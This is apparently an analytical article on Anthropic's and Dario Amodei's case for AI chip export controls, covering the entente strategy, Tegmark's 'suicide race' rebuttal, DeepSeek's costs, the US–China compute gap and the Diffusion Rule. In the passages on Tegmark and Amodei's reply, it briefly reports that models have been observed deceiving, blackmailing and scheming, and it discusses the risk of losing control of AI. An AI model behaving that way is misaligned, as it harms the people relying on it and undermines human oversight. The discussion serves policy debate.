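# Anthropic and Dario Amodei on chip export controls, the "entente" strategy and negotiation with China

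## The entente strategy and the bargain it offers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, has argued since October 2024 that democracies should gain a lead in advanced AI, keep it by denying China the necessary chips, and use it to set the terms on which other countries join them. He originally called this plan an "entente strategy". The plan drew a long rebuttal the same month, and Amodei has since revised parts of it.

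Before Anthropic, Amodei was a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His host at a Council on Foreign Relations event described Anthropic as a "mission-first public benefit corporation". Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out office tasks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI, by January 2026.

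Companies like Anthropic depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once, installed by the thousand in data centres. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that as developers add compute and training tasks, models get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. Because the chips are physical goods, governments can count them and stop them at a border. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects the nation that leads in deploying compute worldwide to hold "critical leverage" over the rules for its use.

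Amodei's proposal built on export controls that the US already had. Export controls are government rules that forbid sending certain goods to certain buyers, or require a licence to do so. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The chip designer Nvidia then sold versions to China that fell just under the limits. In October 2023 the department changed the limits to cover those versions and extended the licence requirement to more countries.

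### The 2024 proposal

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poor countries, and it gives the entente strategy little more than two paragraphs. Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy and peace, because propaganda and surveillance are tools of autocrats and AI will make both more effective. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies.

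His plan for getting there has six parts. The first three are for gaining the advantage and the last three are for using it.

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for powerful AI.
2. It scales quickly, which means building more capable systems with more compute as fast as it can.
3. It blocks or delays adversaries' access to chips and to chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
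5. It offers a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries, if they support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
6. As the group grows, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they too are better off accepting the bargain.

Amodei writes that even a temporary advantage would be enough for the plan to work, and that democracies "may be able to parlay" it into something durable. The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left. He presents this as his "current guess" and adds that balancing carrot and stick would take extraordinarily wise decisions.

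An entente is an understanding between states, usually looser than an alliance, such as the one that linked Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Amodei took the word from RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. In a footnote, he gives "entente strategy" as the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that he says sets out roughly the same plan. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan began there, and it would be a mistake to treat the strategy as RAND's settled view. In a later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put avoiding disaster first and say explicitly that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race.

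Amodei also calls the carrot "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in 1953. The United States would help other countries with civilian nuclear technology, such as research reactors and training, and they would promise to use it peacefully. In both cases, a country with a dangerous technology shares its useful side on conditions. But Eisenhower's conditions concerned the technology, while Amodei's 2024 condition is support for a political strategy. Eisenhower also invited the Soviet Union to contribute to a new international agency from the start, whereas Amodei would bring in the main rival last.

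### What kind of bargain this is

Amodei describes a single bargain with different terms for different countries. A state that is not competing for powerful AI gets a share of the benefits in return for political support. A rival must "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits", and it also avoids having to "fight a superior foe". In both cases, the coalition sets the terms and other countries then decide whether to accept them.

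The entente proposal differs from an arms-control treaty between equals. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, each accepted limits on its own forces and needed some way to check on the other. The entente passage contains no limit on the coalition's own AI, no verification, and no explanation of what "giving up competing" would mean in practice. It could mean closing the largest data centres or only renouncing military uses, and the Chinese government would presumably want to know which.

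The nearest precedent may be the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most members renounce nuclear weapons and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, while five states keep their arsenals. That bargain is also unequal, but the five must pursue disarmament in good faith, and they included the Soviet Union. Other proposals use the same incentive for AI treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines four possible arrangements, including versions of the nuclear treaty and of the agency that inspects nuclear sites, and in each of them access to advanced chips is a key reason to join. A proposal can therefore offer chips or benefits without adopting Amodei's design. "Chips for Peace", a July 2024 proposal that the Institute for Law & AI also carries, is closer to his because the United States and its allies would lead it. But its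 first commitment is that members regulate their own frontier AI, a duty that the entente passage does not mention.

The last step, in which rivals conclude that they are better off joining, has a further difficulty. A few paragraphs later, Amodei hopes that democracies will open channels of information that autocracies cannot block, and that AI will give individuals "powerful tools for undermining repressive governments". A ruling party deciding whether to accept the bargain would consider the threat to its own survival, but in describing that choice Amodei considers only the benefits of AI and the prospect of a losing war. A government could therefore refuse the bargain even if it would leave the country's people much better off.

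### The 2026 version

Amodei returns to the idea at greater length in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), but drops the word "entente". He argues that democracies should form a global coalition around building AI according to their common values, and draw in the rest of the world by making membership steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so. The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies", then admit less naturally aligned countries that are ready to meet its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He hopes the whole world would join, but if it does not, he thinks the coalition would still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay committed to repression.

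In 2024 a country had to support a strategy for promoting democracy to gain entry. In 2026 it has to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States. These include making autonomous weapons answerable to courts, legislatures and senior officers, banning their domestic use, and ending the government's purchase of bulk personal data for surveillance. On paper the new condition concerns how a state uses AI, so a country without free elections might conceivably meet it, though Amodei names no candidates. The change may make little practical difference for China. Amodei had described its government in January as running a high-tech surveillance state that already uses AI against the Uyghurs, and giving that up would mean giving up a good part of how it governs.

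Members also get more from the coalition and owe each other more. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. Amodei cites two pending US bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step towards this policy. Members would also defend one another with AI-driven cyberdefence, drones and shared intelligence, speed up each other's approval of new drugs, and coordinate their response to job losses. Sharing chips is a larger offer than the 2024 promise of "benefits", but it raises a problem that Atoms for Peace also had. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A coalition member that later turned repressive would keep its chips, and the essay does not say how the coalition would expel it or get them back.

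Safety is probably the most important addition. Amodei wants the coalition to coordinate the rules he proposes for American companies. These would require outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and let governments block a model that fails. The 2024 passage had nothing like this. The coalition would now bind its own developers too, although outsiders would still have no say in the rules.

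Amodei has also raised his estimate of what is at stake. In 2024 he expected AI that helps to build better AI to matter less than people might imagine. By January 2026 he was warning of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and becomes hard to catch. In June he compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. If that is right, a temporary lead is worth far more than it seemed in 2024, both to China and to the democracies.

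### Tegmark's objection and Amodei's answer

In October 2024, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, published a rebuttal titled *The Hopium Wars*. He argues from several premises that the entente strategy fails by its own standard. He does not dispute that democracies would use powerful AI better than autocracies would.

He begins by reading "scaling quickly" as racing to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Amodei avoids the term AGI as imprecise, but his "powerful AI" meets that definition and goes beyond it, so the reading seems fair. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which also holds that such a race is self-defeating, points out that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, meaning AI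 far beyond human ability. That distinction does little to defend Amodei's strategy, because his coalition aims to lead in powerful AI itself.

Tegmark's next premise is that if the West races, China "virtually" certainly will too, and both sides will then cut corners on safety. The evidence is weaker than his wording implies. Two years later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share most of his conclusions but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which they take as a reason to avoid provoking a race. Their judgment also suggests that, by October 2026, American talk of winning had not produced the reaction Tegmark thought almost certain.

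Tegmark's argument depends most on the premise that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that current training mostly teaches models not to say bad things, rather than not to want them, and that nobody has published a workable plan for controlling future systems. If so, whoever builds AGI first loses control of it, and so does everyone else. The winner of an ordinary arms race at least comes out ahead of its rival, but Tegmark calls this a suicide race, in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line".

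The conclusion follows if loss of control is close to certain, because who is ahead then makes no difference. If the chance is nearer one in ten, who is ahead matters a lot, and someone who dreads permanent dictatorship could reasonably accept the risk. One of the first people to reply to Tegmark's post identified the crux as whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

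Tegmark would have each country set national safety standards for "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Each would hold back AGI until its makers can give quantitative guarantees of safety. The United States and China would each do this out of self-interest, then harmonise their rules and jointly press the rest of the world to follow. China would help write the rules, but smaller countries would still face terms set by others.

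Rendall and colleagues raise a danger that Tegmark leaves aside and that is relevant to the stick. A state that fears AI will soon let its rival find its submarines or stop its missiles may become quicker to fire in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken. Some analysts doubt that AI could do either. Amodei thinks powerful AI might be able to find and strike nuclear submarines, and argues that democracies therefore cannot rely on nuclear deterrence. A Chinese planner could likewise conclude that China cannot rely on its own deterrent against a coalition that seeks military superiority.

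Amodei's closest answer to Tegmark is in the January 2026 essay. He denies that misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is inevitable or even probable from first principles. He thinks people who predict it mistake a loose argument about incentives for proof, and that real models are stranger and less single-minded than the theory assumes. But he still calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", and lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours researchers have already seen. He also concedes that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states.

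Amodei's answer to this tension is to deny China chips. If China cannot get chips or the machines to make them, its progress slows for a few years, and the democracies gain a buffer that they can "spend" on being careful while still finishing comfortably ahead. A common legal framework would restrain the race among their own companies. He thought stopping altogether was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop, although later in 2026 he did call for slower progress. This changes the original plan more than it may appear to, because by January 2026 the lead comes mainly from holding China back, whereas in 2024 it came partly from the coalition's own speed.

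The buffer answers the charge that the strategy requires recklessness only if the democracies use it. The 2024 bargain did not require them to. The testing rules of June 2026 would go some way toward requiring it if governments adopted them, but in January Amodei had complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic was asking for. The buffer may also be too short. Amodei expects it to last a few years, while Tegmark writes that if beneficial AGI takes another couple of decades, it will be worth the wait. If the control problem takes that long to solve, the lead will run out well before then.

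## Why Amodei thinks chips decide who leads

The buffer exists only if a shortage of chips holds China's AI companies back. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave people reason to doubt that when it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Restricting chips looked much less useful if a company could make a good model for so little money.

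Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's success made the controls even more important. Earlier that month, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, had called for stronger controls in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). They wrote that the incoming administration could establish a historic advantage for the free world. They thought Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was well behind Nvidia and struggling to meet even Chinese demand.

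### Why cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips

Amodei starts from the scaling laws. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei calls this "shifting the curve". In January 2025 he guessed that such ideas were raising efficiency about fourfold a year.

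Suppose a company has $100 million to spend and training becomes four times cheaper. It could train the 60% model for $25 million and leave most of its chips idle, or it could spend the full $100 million on a model that would previously have cost $400 million, which on the illustrative curve solves about 72% of the tasks. Amodei expects companies to choose the better model almost every time, because extra intelligence is worth much more than it costs. So they will want as many chips as before, and probably more.

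The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei expected American labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's ideas that they had not already found. If both sides train equally efficiently, the side with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute.

A new training method can upset this order for a while. Until 2023 developers mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 they added a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in subjects such as maths and coding, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Nobody had spent much on this stage, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could afford it. Amodei explained R1 this way and predicted that the opportunity would end quickly, once companies were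 spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the second stage.

### What DeepSeek's model cost

DeepSeek's $6 million covered the training of one model, while the billions that commentators were comparing it with also pay for American companies' research, failed attempts and models still in development. Amodei instead compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He says Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train and that Anthropic trained it 9 to 12 months before he was writing, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024.

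If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper in the meantime. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by a factor of about two on the curve, which halves the expected cost again. Together, these factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper than Sonnet without any breakthrough. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost a little under $4 million, and if Sonnet cost $50 million, a little over $6 million, so DeepSeek's figure is about what one would expect.

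This result depends on Amodei's own estimates, and he was judging a competitor, but it is fairly robust. Even if V3 had been as good as Sonnet, the trend would have predicted a training cost of roughly $7 million to $13 million, at most about twice DeepSeek's. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money.

DeepSeek also had plenty of chips by the standards of the time. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, though Amodei could not confirm this. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. Some of the chips were legal to sell to China, some had probably arrived before a ban, and some were probably smuggled. He took the mixture as evidence that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only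 the best chips. It is also evidence that the controls had been too loose and too late to stop a company of DeepSeek's size.

### A bipolar or a unipolar world

Amodei thought tens of thousands of chips would soon be too few. He forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips, and thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting them too. He thought the controls could work at that scale because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

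If China gets millions of chips, the world becomes "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. Amodei does not expect this balance to be stable. He thinks China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take the lead in everything.

If China cannot get the chips, only the United States and its allies have such models, and the world becomes "unipolar", at least temporarily. Amodei was unsure how long this would last, but he thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build smarter AI, the process behind the "runaway advantage" he warned of a year later. His 2024 essay did not give this reason for hoping a lead would last.

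In a footnote, Amodei writes that he wants to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, without denying them the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. But the same chips and models serve both military and civilian purposes. China could still receive new drugs or use AI services that run abroad, though it would then depend on its rival for them. Amodei does not discuss why it would accept that.

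### The chip gap and the model gap in late 2026

Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow greatly, and it has. In January 2025 he put DeepSeek's reported stock at between a third and a half of the number of chips in Colossus, the data centre of the American company xAI. Cottier and Bye (2026), working partly from satellite images, report in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that by November 2026 Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, had about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. One company's stock and a single site are not strictly comparable, but national figures also show a large gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of all the AI compute installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

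The gap in domestic production is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's, so Huawei's total output comes to roughly 1/25 as much compute.

These figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites the South China Morning Post's forecast that these rentals will equal 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H100 dates from 2022, and many companies would share the total, but China would then have access to the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted to keep from it. The forecast may already be out of date, because the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's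 Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that in November Washington and the American AI companies moved to block smuggling, renting abroad and the copying of American models together.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Researchers usually measure the model gap by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so this is a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries, though it leaves out unreleased models.

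*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model for download on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, so the model was about 52 days behind when it launched.

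The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), makes a similar comparison using an index of cyber skills alone, on which the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI. His figure does not conflict with Raschka's, because a model can be close to the frontier in general and further behind in a demanding speciality. The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates probably understate how far behind the Chinese models are.

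Amodei's prediction that the cheap opening would soon close has held up less well than his prediction about chips. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, about twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for more recent models. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that he was surprised the closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have.

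A rough calculation shows how far behind China should be if only chips mattered. Amodei guesses that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute therefore grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 10 months behind, and one with a twenty-fifth about 17 months. Most of the measured lags are shorter, though the lag on private benchmarks is close to 10 months. Chips appear to matter roughly as Amodei thought, but something is helping Chinese companies make up part of the difference.

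One likely candidate is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has to discover how to solve hard problems, while the follower trains on the solutions, which takes far less compute. The leader cannot gain efficiency this way because it has no stronger model to copy. Distillation could therefore bring a follower close without ever putting it ahead, which would fit a lag that stays at a few months.

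In January 2025 Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. Anthropic has since asked policymakers to disrupt Chinese efforts to do so, in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. The company still calls chips the most important ingredient there and describes the export controls as "incredibly successful". But the request in effect revises Amodei's January 2025 argument, because chips alone do not decide who leads if a rival can gain part of the lead by training on the answers of a model that is on sale.

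Distillation may not explain everything either. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's model also had strong hacking abilities. Zhipu is unlikely to have had much access to Mythos Preview, although it could have learned from other strong models on the market.

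A compute lead is also useful when two countries' best models are equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably catch up that year and identified total compute as the American advantage. A developer needs chips to train a model and more chips to run each copy. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of millions of copies, so if China had an equally good model but a seventh as many chips as the United States, it could run only about a seventh as many copies.

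So far the world is neither bipolar nor unipolar in Amodei's sense. China has not matched the United States in chips, but its companies release models only months behind the American ones. Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027. A lead of a few months would matter more if AI began to sharply speed up its own development.

### Whether the controls help China in the long run

Some critics think the controls strengthen the companies they are supposed to hold back. In the same week as Amodei's essay, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls may be accelerating China's progress, because engineers with few chips learn to use them better. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations, since every company benefits from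 efficiency, whether or not its chips are scarce.

Scarcity may well have pushed Chinese engineers to be more efficient, but the controls would backfire only if those gains outweighed all the compute China lost and American companies failed to copy them. The measured lags do not suggest this has happened. A later Brookings article attributes Chinese AI companies' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. Amodei was therefore probably wrong to call the controls the "only thing" between China and millions of chips.

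Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for 33 years, objected that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gains the money and customers it needs to improve. Huang had a commercial interest in selling to China, just as Amodei has one in holding back Chinese competitors. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, with the finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive.

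The reply is that a shortage of machines limits Huawei more than a shortage of customers. Somala and Bye note that US controls also cover the lithography machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making its chips bigger and wiring thousands of them together, and it plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030. Nvidia is expected to start stacking in 2028, with better layers. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind until 2030, however much it sells.

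This reply to Huang holds for the rest of the decade, but only while the controls on chipmaking equipment stay in place. A protected market could still help Huawei in the 2030s, once China has its own machines. Amodei can accept that risk because he expects the decisive period to come by 2027. Someone who expects it in the late 2030s has much more reason to worry about what China is learning to build because of the controls.

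## What Anthropic has asked the US government to do about chips

Since March 2025, Anthropic has argued in Washington that the US government has little time to tighten its chip export controls if the decisive period comes by 2027. Anthropic's most detailed requests concerned the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

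### How the Diffusion Rule worked

Earlier controls had covered China and a few dozen other countries, and Chinese companies got round them by buying chips through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was meant to close this route by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for low-risk buyers. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published the rule in President Biden's last week in office. It sorted countries into three tiers:

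- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy chips without a licence if they promised, among other things, not to pass them on to companies from elsewhere.
- Tier 2 was most of the world, from India and Brazil to Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. These countries faced limits on quantity.
- Tier 3 was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau. The existing near-ban stayed in place.

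The bureau counted chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts the cap for each Tier 2 country into about 50,000 Nvidia H100s for the whole of 2025 to 2027. A Tier 2 buyer could get chips in three ways:

1. It could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, as long as the seller notified the bureau.
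2. For more than that, the seller had to apply for a licence. The bureau would normally approve until the country reached its cap, and then refuse. A government that gave the United States satisfactory security assurances could get up to double the cap.
3. A company could pass a security review and become a "validated end user" with a separate allowance. By 2027 it could have the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in each country.

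The bureau set the allowance for validated companies about a year behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. Tier 2 countries could therefore use AI widely and train good models, but probably not the best ones.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without having trained it and more easily remove its safeguards. The bureau required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and would normally refuse it unless the recipient came from Tier 1. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. People in Tier 2 could still use American models over the internet.

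### Anthropic's comments on the rule

In Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent at the end of April, the company strongly supported the rule and urged the government not to pause it while considering changes. It wanted three:

- Tier 2 countries with secure data centres and good export controls should be able to get more chips or move up a tier, for example by signing an agreement with the United States. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. They would align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
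- The government should lower the threshold of 1,700 chips.
- The bureau should get more money and staff for enforcement. Anthropic did not name a sum.

Suppose a Brazilian cloud company wanted 1,500 H100s, worth about $35 million. Under the rule, it could have bought them without a licence, and the same number again the next year, and neither purchase would have counted toward Brazil's cap. If it wanted 20,000, the seller would have needed a licence, and the rest of Brazil would have had 30,000 left under the cap until the end of 2027.

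Anthropic's changes would have made the small purchase harder. The company proposed no new threshold, but if the government had chosen 500 chips, the order for 1,500 would have needed a licence and used 3% of Brazil's cap. The large purchase might have become easier, because Brazil could have earned a higher cap or avoided the cap by moving up to Tier 1.

Anthropic wanted the lower threshold because of smuggling. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its comments, warned that people could make several purchases just under the limit. The limit of 1,700 chips was a yearly total for each final owner, whoever sold the chips, so splitting purchases would not have let one owner buy more. But ten shell companies could have bought 17,000 H100s a year between them, worth about $400 million, and Anthropic noted that Chinese firms were setting up such companies quickly.

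Anthropic gave several reasons for acting immediately. It repeated Amodei's forecast of powerful AI by 2027 and warned that any delay would let Chinese companies stockpile chips, as they had by ordering $16 billion worth of one Nvidia model before the government restricted it. It also argued that the benefit of the controls would grow with time, because countries stuck with older chips could face training costs ten times higher by 2027.

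Anthropic also wanted the caps to push companies to build data centres in the United States, a reason that had less to do with China. It feared that cheap energy and subsidies would draw data centres abroad, as had happened with solar panel and battery manufacturing, until the country depended on others for its compute.

Most of these requests were already in the submission that Anthropic (2025) sent to the White House science office on 6 March. In it, Anthropic asked for the lower threshold, the enforcement money and the agreements for large data centres, though its proposed terms for the agreements did not yet mention remote use. Its other main request was for controls on the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale to China. Anthropic conceded that the H20 was worse than the H100 for initial training, but said it excelled at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in large quantities.

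### What Oracle and Nvidia said

In *America Last?*, Ken Glueck (2025) called the Diffusion Rule "incomprehensible and unworkable". He was an executive vice president at Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centres around the world. Under the rule, a validated American cloud company had to keep at least half its AI computing power at home, and could put no more than 25% in Tier 2 countries and no more than 7% in any one of them. Glueck pointed out that a company that used its full 7% in three countries would have little left for the other 140.

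He concluded that most countries would get no chips from these companies. That follows only if the cloud companies all chose the same few countries. Buyers could also get chips under the ordinary country caps. His complaint about security seems stronger. He wrote that validated data centres had to meet a federal standard that requires a location under US jurisdiction, so no foreign data centre could comply.

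Glueck also predicted that countries short of American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. Huawei's limited production made this unlikely to happen on a large scale before the 2030s.

Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson responded to Anthropic, telling CNBC that these were "tall tales" and that American firms should focus on innovation.

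News outlets had reported both incidents, but they are poor evidence about AI chips, and Anthropic weakened its case by leading with the lobsters. Anthropic's own footnote shows that the fake pregnancy concealed about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers. Another case it cited involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each, when an H100 cost more than $20,000. Large-scale smuggling was a real problem, though, and Anthropic's best example was a case in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme that Anthropic says supplied DeepSeek with Nvidia servers.

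### Two purposes for the same controls

Anthropic did not mention negotiating with China in either 2025 submission. The agreements it proposed were with countries that might leak chips to China. It wrote that export controls would give "maximum strategic leverage" if the government acted immediately, but it meant leverage for staying ahead. In October 2024, Amodei had described a bargain in which denying chips to rivals would be followed by an offer. Anthropic asked Washington for the denial and left out the offer. It may have judged that an administration interested in American dominance would not want to hear about it.

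The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control, supported the same rule for a different purpose. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discussed how the rule could help reduce catastrophic risks from AI, particularly through its role in a coordinated pause on dangerous development. MIRI also asked for changes to the compute allowances and the definition of controlled models.

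A pause would require governments to know where the large stocks of chips are. The bureau expected its worldwide licences to show where chips went, who owned them and what they were for. Those records could help several countries pause together, as well as helping the United States stay ahead. Anthropic's 2025 requests would have helped build that licensing system, but the company did not ask the government to use it for a pause.

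### The H20 and the H200

By the time the institute published its comment on 14 May 2025, the bureau had announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The government restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, about six weeks after Anthropic asked it to, but reversed the decision in July. Anthropic objected that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. This is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, and it limits how well the chip runs reasoning models. Anthropic also argued that selling American chips to China would not stop the Chinese Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance.

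By December 2025 the debate had shifted to the H200, a much more powerful chip. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, asked a Senate subcommittee to resist pressure to allow H200 sales to China. Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, but he told the senators that the Biden administration had acted too slowly.

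He also asked for stricter limits on chipmaking equipment, including spare parts and servicing from allied countries. He thought equipment gave the US more lasting leverage than chips, because China can stockpile or smuggle chips but would find a full set of machines very hard to replace. Third, he asked the government to stop Chinese companies from accessing American chips and models remotely.

Chhabra warned of a deal with China in which the United States would keep supplying its most advanced technology, in return for licences to buy Chinese minerals and magnets, until China no longer needed the technology. Six days after the hearing, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

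### The two scenarios for 2028

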